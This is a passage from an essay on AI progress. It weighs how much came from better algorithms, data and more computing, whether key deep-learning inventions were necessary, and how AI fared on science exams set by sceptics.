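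Their conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. They used a threefold annual gain in efficiency, but also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold gain. If research effort still triples every year, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to pass it. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would fall short under either estimate. People's estimates of their own speed are a poor basis for such a close comparison, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

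Even a strong feedback loop might stop without more chips. Some improvements, including part of the Transformer's advantage, grow with the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the company trains with more computing. They acknowledge that researchers may have found improvements of this sort because they expected ever larger computers, and that they might find others if the supply of chips stopped growing.

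Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which would raise *T* and let them use the waiting algorithms. But they also need data centres to house the chips, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

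## How much of AI's progress came from better algorithms rather than more computing?

Kurzweil's best example against Allen came from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the cheapest plan within limits such as the hours each machine can run. With the computers and methods of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The mathematician Martin Grötschel supplied the figures, and President Obama's science advisers publicised them in 2010.

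Over fifteen years, these factors correspond to yearly rates of

1,000^(1/15) ≈ 1.6 and 43,000^(1/15) ≈ 2.0.

Each year, processors became about 60 per cent faster and the algorithms doubled in speed. If AI software improved like this, forecasters who extended only the hardware trend would expect human-level AI much too late.

### Is linear programming typical?

Linear programming itself did not keep up this pace. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the measurements. Robert Bixby found that successive versions of one leading program became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. But when Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared programs from about 2001 with those of 2020, better algorithms had brought only a ninefold gain, or about 12 per cent a year, while better hardware had brought a twentyfold gain, or about 17 per cent a year.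 On problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to build, better algorithms brought a 50-fold gain, or about 23 per cent a year.

Averages like these miss part of the improvement, because there were many problems the old programs could not finish. For 62 per cent of the problems in one recent benchmark, the time needed fell from more than a day to an average of 104 seconds.

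Johannes Fichte and colleagues compared hardware and algorithms more directly by getting old computers and old SAT solvers running again. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Over those twenty years, better software had therefore helped about as much as better hardware.

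Katja Grace (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. She collected records for SAT solving, the games of chess and Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, optimisation and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain around half of that. Grace warned that some of her examples had come to her attention because they had improved so much. The same is true of Kurzweil's examples.

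Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) reduced this bias by using textbooks and research papers to study 113 families of algorithms, including those that had not improved. About half had improved little or not at all. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware.

How much a better algorithm helps can depend on the size of the problem. To find duplicate files without comparing every pair, a program can first sort them so that identical ones end up side by side. Sorting cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 50 for a thousand files and about 25,000 for a million. The gains from better neural network algorithms also vary with scale, so no single number describes them.

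### What better algorithms saved in AI

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, measured how much computing later image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy AlexNet had reached in 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper.

For language models, Ho and Besiroglu's team could not retrain every old system, so they estimated the saving statistically. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow:

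loss = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. They then let each weight and each word count for more in later years, as if newer methods made a network larger than it really was. Using published results for some 200 models from 2012 to 2023, they looked for the yearly growth that fitted best. The computing needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the saving could be anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

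Researchers combine such a figure with the growth of computing in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

An algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result has an efficiency of 2, and a company that adopts it can do as much as if it had bought twice as many chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that from 2014 to 2023 efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while the physical computing used for training rose about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore rose 22-billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. Algorithms get

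log(22,000) / log(22,000,000,000) ≈ 0.42,

or 42 per cent, and computing gets the other 58. The same calculation gives algorithms 61 per cent of the credit in Kurzweil's example.

The hardware forecasts, including Moravec's and Kurzweil's, were based on the falling price of computing, though, and developers can also get more computing by spending more. At Nordhaus's pace, a dollar would have bought about 50 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2014. The remaining factor of 20,000 came mostly from larger budgets. On the logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware then accounts for about 17 per cent of the growth in effective compute, larger budgets for 41 per cent and algorithms for 42 per cent.

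The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. The largest efficiency gain directly observable in the data was below 10,000, because nobody in 2014 had trained a model large enough for the full comparison.

### Credit depends on the order

Logarithms give a single split of the credit between algorithms and computing only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every size. Otherwise, the split depends on which change comes first. Suppose a new architecture saves a factor of 10 in a small network and a factor of 1,000 in one trained with a million times as much computing. Moving from the small old network to the large new one increases effective compute by a factor of a billion. If a developer changes the architecture first, it contributes a factor of 10, or a ninth of the total on a logarithmic scale. If she adds the computing first, the architecture contributes a factor of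 1,000, or a third of the total.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of its small experiments. The choice of starting point can even determine whether any progress appears. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern design becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers.

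A common remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which one could add the factors. This gives a definite answer, but the orders it averages over are hypothetical. Ho and colleagues used it to give algorithms between 5 and 40 per cent of the credit for language models' progress, depending on which models they compared. Algorithms got 41 per cent between a simple network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but 7 per cent between a Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. These shares refer to improvement in predicting text rather than to computing saved, which is another reason they differ from the 42 per cent above.

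The same problem appears on a much smaller scale in a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. His copy misread about 80 of roughly 2,000 test digits.

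Karpathy then added methods from the following three decades, including a different loss function, a better rule for adjusting the weights, and small random shifts of the training images. These cut errors by roughly 60 per cent, to about 30, without making the network any bigger. Training the 1989 version on 50,000 images left about 55 errors, and combining the new methods with the extra images left about 25. The new methods therefore remove 50 errors if they are added before the extra images but 30 if they are added after, while the images' contribution rises from 5 to 25.

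Computing also contributed in a way these numbers don't show. The shifted images helped only with more passes through the training data, though such passes had barely helped the original network. The extra passes would have taken days rather than minutes on the 1989 workstation.

### Is better data an algorithm?

In these estimates, "algorithmic progress" often means any improvement that growth in computing does not explain, including gains from better training data. Ho and Besiroglu's team acknowledged that, with their method, they could not tell whether a network had learned more from the same text or had been given better text. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* summarises the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that data account for most of the improvement. Developers used to train on web pages more or less as they found them, but they now filter the pages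 heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text to represent each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained networks on different combinations of design and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Going from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and going from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain in efficiency came from data. Counting data separately therefore reduces the share of progress due to algorithms in the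 strict sense.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. If they were completely independent, their combined saving would be about 44-fold. The measured combined saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Some of the difference may be noise, since Patel and Han extrapolated some results and could not tune every design equally well. But Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several improvements to networks. The combination saved a factor of 7.9, although the individual savings multiplied to 21.7. Multiplying the savings from individual inventions therefore tends to overstate the total.

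The experiment was also tiny, since the largest Llama 3 model took more than three million times as much computing to train as Patel and Han's biggest networks. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. They also think new designs mattered less for saving computing than for keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, as it tended to do when networks grew. Such a design might save no computing in a small network, but without it a company could not use a hundred thousand chips. It then makes little sense to divide the credit for progress between the design and the chips.

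### Estimates since late 2025

The eight-month figure covers models up to 2023 and leaves out everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it to reason. Later estimates are mostly higher and even less certain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. This work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

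capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much a model gains from extra computing and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

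The result depends heavily on *k*. The second Llama generation gives a fourfold saving a year, the third (Llama 3.1) gives a twentyfold saving, and the full range is 1 to 50. The same uncertainty affects the split between computing and algorithms. With a fixed amount of computing, better algorithms and data would have raised the best models' capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual rise was 0.55, so algorithms and data could explain anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of recent progress.

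*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, used a more direct method. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it tracked the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach that score, and calculated how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The typical rate was 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

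The full version of the post lists the rates for individual scores, which range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that took an enormous amount of computing. About a week later, Anthropic released a model with a similar score and much lower estimated compute. That drop was too large to have come from a week of progress in algorithms. Removing Grok 3 still left a very steep trend at that score, but one reader objected that a method this sensitive to single models is unreliable. Newer models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the benchmark.

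The "catch-up" in MIRI's title refers to how soon a rival can afford what the leader already has. A company that wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on the larger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the original, which supplied the answers. The leader cannot distil a model that does not exist yet, so its own progress may be much slower.

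Epoch AI's post collects estimates of algorithmic progress whose ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though its author says he might give different numbers on another day. He was also a lead author of the eight-month estimate, and he reports Parker Whitfill's objection that it wrongly assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

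A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with what changed inside the models. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, so the later model should be nearly a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. The post suggests that part of the gap comes from better data, and part from a few inventions whose savings grew as companies built larger models. If so, some of the progress credited to new algorithms came from using old ones with more chips.

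### Cheaper results and new results

All these measurements start from something that an earlier method could already do, or that researchers assume it could have done. Algorithmic efficiency is the ratio

computing the old method needs / computing the new method needs

for the same result. In Kurzweil's example the old method would have found the best plan after 82 years. George Dantzig had worked out how to solve such problems in 1947, and everybody agreed on what counted as a solution. The later work made the search faster.

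The software bottleneck objection is mainly about tasks for which nobody has a method. The ratio of the computing an old method needs to the computing a new one needs can't be calculated if the old method would never succeed or no new method exists. The fall in computing needed for image recognition after AlexNet does not show how anyone in 2011 could have predicted when AlexNet would appear. Kurzweil's example is a good answer to people who think software hardly improves, but it does not answer Allen and Greaves, who doubted that anybody knew what the software for human-level thought should do.

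In practice, the two kinds of progress are harder to separate. A factory manager cannot wait 82 years for an answer, so the faster algorithms made something possible for her that wasn't before. Cheaper training also lets a company train a more capable model on the same budget, and that model may do things no earlier model did. And if existing methods would eventually reach human-level AI, any reduction in the computing they need would bring that date closer.

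The efficiency figures assume that existing methods would reach the same results with enough computing, which is the point in dispute. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved scores on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. It could calculate this because earlier models already scored well above zero on those tests, so it could estimate how much larger they would have to be to catch up. But if every earlier model failed a problem, there is no trend to extend. A model ten times larger might have solved it without the new training, or no size might have been enough, and the only way to find out is to build the larger model.

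## Were deep learning's main inventions necessary, or would others have served?

Modern AI required new methods as well as faster computers. How much an invention matters to a hardware forecast depends on what would have happened without it. It may be necessary, so that no amount of computing would give the result without it. It may save computation, so that people without it would have got the same result later, on bigger computers. Or it may be replaceable, because another method would have done about as well. If AI depended on a necessary invention, McCarthy was right that nobody could predict the date of AI from hardware. An invention that saves computation only brings that date forward, by an amount forecasters can try to estimate, and a replaceable one hardly affects it.

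### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the loss. Without it, a program could change one weight slightly, run the network again to see whether the loss fell, and repeat this for every weight. A network with 12 million weights would need 12 million runs for each adjustment, whereas backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs. This reduces the computation by a factor of four million, equivalent to about 35 years of hardware progress at Nordhaus's pace.

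That comparison is unfair because better alternatives exist. A program can repeatedly change all the weights at random and move them towards the changes that worked. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games this way in 2017, and needed only 3 to 10 times as much play as a standard method that used backpropagation. On handwritten digits, though, their method was as much as 1,000 times slower. Hardware progress would take about 16 years to make up a factor of 1,000, and the gap probably widens as networks grow, because random changes are less informative when there are more weights.

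Backpropagation saves so much computation that today's language models would probably not exist yet without it. The brain is some evidence that another efficient method is possible, since neuroscientists have not found that it uses backpropagation. But nobody has trained a leading language model with a method copied from the brain.

### Convolution

A convolution applies the same few weights to every patch of a picture. In a plain network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. For a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and a next layer with as many units, a plain network needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, while a convolution with 5 × 5 pixel patches needs 25.

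In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether researchers could train a very big plain network instead. Their record-setting network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier convolutional networks. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, about 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reduced the errors to 31 by combining several plain networks.

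However, the plain network learned from the distorted training images to ignore small changes in a digit's shape, which is part of what convolution builds in. The researchers rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. In 2012 the same laboratory broke the plain networks' record with convolutional networks that made only 23 errors.

Photographs are a harder test because the object can be anywhere in the picture. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained plain networks on small photographs in ten categories. A plain network treats a picture as a list of numbers, and would learn just as well if somebody scrambled every picture's pixels in the same way. The best plain network got 75.4 per cent right when trained only on the test's own 50,000 training images, while a convolutional network got 93.2 per cent. A plain network first trained on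 12 million other photographs, which took about 100 hours on one graphics card, got 94.2 per cent.

The extra images did not close the gap everywhere. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, the plain network reached 51.5 per cent accuracy even after combining its predictions for 100 crops of each picture. A fairly small convolutional network reached 69.7 per cent without any extra images, though it also used sharper pictures. Bachmann and colleagues found that plain networks need especially large amounts of data. With 100 times more computing, a Transformer does best with about ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, while a plain network does best with about five times the weights and twenty times the data. Convolution therefore saves data as well as computation, and faster chips alone can't make up for a shortage of images.

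Vision Transformers are a more practical alternative. They cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from different patches. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that large vision Transformers trained on large datasets beat ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, by a significant margin. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many such comparisons used old convolutional designs and gave them less computing. They trained a newer design on about four billion labelled images, then adapted it to ImageNet:

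| Network | Training time (thousand processor-core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest convolutional network | 110 | 90.4% |
| Vision Transformer ViT-g/14 | 120 | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer SoViT-400m/14 | 130 | 90.3% |
| Vision Transformer ViT-G/14 | 280 | 90.45% |

The times for the Transformers are estimates, and the convolutional design suits this type of chip unusually well. Even so, convolution and attention look nearly replaceable in image recognition.

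### How much human design is left?

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the most effective AI methods have been general ones that exploit computing, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI had always needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that people had only changed where they applied it. His first example was convolution, which engineers designed so that a network recognises an object wherever it appears in the frame. He thought that making the network learn this would increase the computation needed "by many orders of magnitude". He also argued that people who replace built-in knowledge with huge training sets still supply knowledge through the labels they choose. The special treatment of 1s and 7s in the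 digit experiment is a small example.

Smith and colleagues sided with Sutton, writing that computing and data matter most. But they limited this claim to "sensibly designed" networks, meaning those flexible enough for the task and stable in training. This partly supports Rodney Brooks, since researchers spent decades learning how to design such networks. Vision Transformers contain human design too, because they apply the same weights to every patch of an image.

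His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks computing is enough by itself, but it supports the software bottleneck objection less well. Cutting a picture into patches takes very little knowledge of how people see. And if two rather different designs reach the same accuracy with the same amount of computing, progress in image recognition did not depend on finding one correct design.

### Residual connections

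A residual connection lets a layer's input skip the layer and rejoin its output:

output = *x* + *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the input and *f* is what the layer computes. This helps with training very deep networks. Backpropagation sends a signal back through every layer, and if each layer multiplies it by 0.8, only about two ten-billionths of it remains after 100 layers. With residual connections, the signal also has a route around each layer.

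In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training images. With residual connections, they could train 152 layers, and they won that year's ImageNet contest. But networks do not always need such connections. The much shallower plain networks of Bachmann and colleagues improved with more computing at nearly the same rate without residual connections as with them. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google trained a network with 10,000 layers and no residual connections by choosing the starting weights very carefully.

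In 2023, Bobby He and colleagues found that, with several other adjustments, deep Transformer language models without residual connections could match ordinary ones after about five times as many training steps. Hardware improves fivefold in less than four years at Nordhaus's pace, so residual connections seem to be one of the inventions that save computation.

### What the Transformer added to language models

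An LSTM carries forward a summary of fixed size as it reads, whereas a Transformer's attention lets it look back at every earlier word. For each word, the network computes a query *q*, and for each word it can look back at, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, all of them lists of numbers. Leaving out a scaling constant, it then calculates

output = Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, where *aᵢ* = exp(*q* · *kᵢ*) / Σ exp(*q* · *kⱼ*).

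The weight *aᵢ* is large when the query and the key match well. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can learn to give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing the Transformer and several later refinements saved. They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the fixed function inside each unit, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of optimizer, the rule for adjusting weights, changed it by a factor of 1.67. The choice of where the network normalises its numbers, which keeps them from becoming too large or small, changed it by a factor of 1.87. Different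 schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5 per cent difference.

Gundlach and colleagues then undid four of the later changes at once. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern network work well together, so replacing one part with an old version lowers efficiency more than inventing that part had raised it. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold at this size. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

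Larger networks explained much of the difference. The researchers trained Transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted each design's results to

loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^−*α*,

where *C* is the computing used for training and *A* is a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one close to the 2017 design, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Six years of refinements had barely changed the exponent, while the switch from the LSTM had changed it a lot.

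### Why a small difference in exponents matters

Suppose that one design's error falls as *C*^−0.06 and another's as *C*^−0.05, and that they do equally well with one unit of computing. When the better design uses *C* units, the worse one needs an amount *C*′ for which

*C*′^0.05 = *C*^0.06, so *C*′ = *C*^1.2.

If the better design uses a million units, the worse one needs 10^7.2, about 16 times as many. If the better design uses a trillion, the worse one needs 10^14.4, about 250 times as many. Researchers experimenting with small networks could easily miss such an advantage.

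But a worse exponent need not ruin a hardware forecast. If computing grows by the same percentage every year, the worse design takes 20 per cent longer than the better one to reach any given error. At Nordhaus's pace, computing grows a millionfold in about 32 years, so the worse design would take about 38 years to reach the error that the better one reaches in 32.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the amount of computing developers used in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer saved a factor of 352. Developers had also been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting the balance saved another factor of 3.7. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted saved a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360, or 81 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The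 Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the explained part. The unexplained factor of 6.5 may come from better data, many small inventions or errors in the estimates.

These errors could be large, because 2023 models used roughly 100,000 times as much computing as the biggest networks in the experiment. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the curves fixed at a point the experiment covered, can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Researchers also know less about how to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Longer passages might have widened it, though. The experiment's passages were only 128 tokens long, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that LSTMs fall behind mainly on words late in a long passage.

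If the factor of 352 is right, the Transformer's advantage equaled about 13 years of hardware progress at Nordhaus's pace. But developers were also spending more, and the computing used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers without the Transformer would have made up the difference in about four years. This assumes that an LSTM with the same loss would have the same abilities, which nobody has checked at that size.

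### Newer recurrent models

Recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward as the LSTM does, have since improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, in 672 training runs with up to 7 billion weights. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same computing across the whole range of training budgets, the largest of which was about 30,000 times the smallest. Part of the reason is that a Transformer's attention compares every word with every earlier one, so a passage ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. The work in a recurrent network grows only tenfold, which leaves more computing for a larger model.

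Three of the five authors work for the company that develops xLSTM, and the training settings came from an earlier xLSTM model. The Transformer they used was also a 2023 design. The result still suggests that recurrence was not what held the LSTM back. But xLSTM's memory uses queries, keys and values, as attention does, so researchers would not have had it without the Transformer. xLSTM's designers also removed the step that forced the old LSTM to process training text one word at a time, which wasted most of a GPU's speed.

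Results from hybrid models suggest that a little attention is enough. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere trained several models with 8 billion weights. A purely recurrent model did well on many tests but was poor at exact recall, such as finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which used attention in a quarter of its layers. That year, however, the Chinese company MiniMax replaced a hybrid with a model that used full attention in every layer, because it had found the hybrid weaker at complicated reasoning.

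### Architectures that fail to scale

Some rivals work, but not every design would. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 language models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. They fitted a line to each design's results, where a steeper slope means more improvement from extra computing. For predicting text, the slope was 0.54 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.32 for a convolutional design. It was 0.25 for the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less computing, and 0.08 for ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer. On tests of language understanding, ALBERT got worse as it grew.

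The ranking of architectures also changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, predicted text slightly better than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size and worse at the largest.

Tay and colleagues trained every design with the same settings, which came from work on ordinary Transformers, so some of the other designs might have done better with their own settings. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) also found laws of the same form in different architectures, with exponents that depended on details such as the training algorithm. The Performer failed, but xLSTM, another alternative to attention that needs less compute, later succeeded. The Transformer therefore seems to be one of several designs that work, among many that don't, and researchers needed large-scale experiments to tell them apart.

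### Large-scale pre-training

Pre-training means training a network on a large, general collection of data before training it for a particular purpose. It has helped every kind of network discussed here. The convolutional family that Smith and colleagues used reached at best 86.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without extra data and 90.4 per cent after pre-training, although the pre-trained network was larger.

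For language models, pre-training comes closer to being necessary. Developers now improve models by rewarding correct answers, but this works only if the model sometimes gives one. A network with random weights that picks from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in

50,000^10 ≈ 10^47 attempts.

No foreseeable computer could make that many. Developers could start with much easier tasks and work up. Programs that learn Go from nothing do this by playing opponents as weak as themselves, but nobody has produced a broadly capable language model this way. The exact form of pre-training matters less. OpenAI's GPT learned in 2018 by predicting the next word, and Google's BERT, released a few months later, learned by filling in missing words. Both did well on many language tasks.

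### Inventions that several people made

Several people discovered backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for calculating derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos described its use for training models in his 1974 thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, a year before the paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it famous. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with convolutional layers by 1980, and Alexander Waibel used a similar idea for speech in 1987, two years before LeCun's postcode reader. In 2015 Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues published highway networks about seven months before the Microsoft team published residual connections. Both let signals skip layers.

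This is evidence that the inventors were replaceable, and backpropagation apparently did not depend on any one person. It doesn't show that other inventions would have served, since several people can independently find the only method that works. But it is still useful to a forecaster, because even a necessary idea causes little delay when many people are close to having it.

The evidence is limited because these researchers shared much of the same mathematics and literature, so they were not fully independent, and because nobody can list the useful ideas that remain undiscovered. An idea can also exist for years with little effect, as backpropagation did between 1974 and 1986. The Transformer, which matters most in the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, has a weaker record of independent invention. Other researchers had used attention before 2017, but only one team is known to have built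 a language system from it without recurrence or convolution. Others might have done so a year or two later, but the team's publication ruled out any later independent invention.

### What later comparisons cannot show

Researchers who test old designs today usually train them with modern methods. Bachmann and colleagues trained plain networks with a 2023 optimizer, and the networks needed a form of normalisation from 2016 to train reliably at every size. Gundlach and colleagues also used a modern optimizer for the LSTM that was their pre-Transformer baseline. Earlier LSTM designers recommended dropout, which randomly switches off units, but Gundlach and colleagues left it out because it made the results worse on large collections of web text.

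Convolution can match attention today partly because of methods that people developed while working on attention. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) turned a standard convolutional network into one that could compete with vision Transformers, using design choices that other researchers had already tried separately. Training the original network with methods close to those developed for vision Transformers raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent, before any change to its design. The finished network scored 82.0 per cent.

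Money is another reason history might have gone differently without the Transformer. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at around $5 million. If OpenAI had needed a hundred times as much computing to match it with an LSTM, training would have cost around $500 million, at a time when nobody had shown that such a model was worth building. Developers could make up for a missing invention by spending more only if somebody was willing to fund it, and investors became willing largely because of what Transformers had already done.

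## How did AI fare on tests that sceptics had set in advance?

Once the results are known, both sides can pick the evidence that suits them. This is harder with a test described before any machine could pass it, though people can still argue about what the test measured. Paul Allen funded one such test.

### School science exams

Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions about much of science. His company Vulcan started Project Halo in the early 2000s to build it, and Greaves later worked on the project. In a pilot study, three teams of specialists translated 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus into formal logic by hand. Their programs did about as well as the median student on new exam questions, but the translation cost about $10,000 a page.

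The Allen Institute for AI chose easier exams, made up of multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13. The best program in its contest, which ended in 2016, scored 59.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. In 2019, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that the institute's own system, Aristo, scored 91.6 per cent on New York's exam for the same age. The two tests used different questions of the same kind.

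Aristo combined eight programs. Clark and colleagues also scored most of them separately, which shows where the improvement came from:

| Method | Eighth grade | Twelfth grade | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching text for the answer | 66.6% | 41.2% | – |
| Hand-built reasoning | 61.4% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| Pre-trained language model (RoBERTa) | 88.2% | 82.3% | 64.6% |
| All of Aristo | 91.6% | 83.5% | 64.3% |

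The hand-built program extracted simple statements from text and looked for the set that best connected the question to an answer. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT with more pre-training. The researchers trained it further on about 88,000 reading comprehension questions from English exams in China, and on several thousand science questions.

On the eighth-grade test of 119 questions, RoBERTa alone got 105 right and the whole Aristo system got 109. On the 1,172 hardest questions, which the researchers had selected because simple methods failed on them, the whole system got three fewer right than RoBERTa alone. Search still mattered, because it gave RoBERTa up to ten relevant sentences with each question. In a sample of 30 mistakes, 17 were on questions for which the search had found nothing that supported the right answer.

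Aristo skipped every exam question that had a diagram or needed a written answer, which left only about a quarter of the eighth-grade questions. The wording of the options also gave slight clues to the answers, since a version that never saw the questions got 38 per cent, but this is far too little to explain a score above 90.

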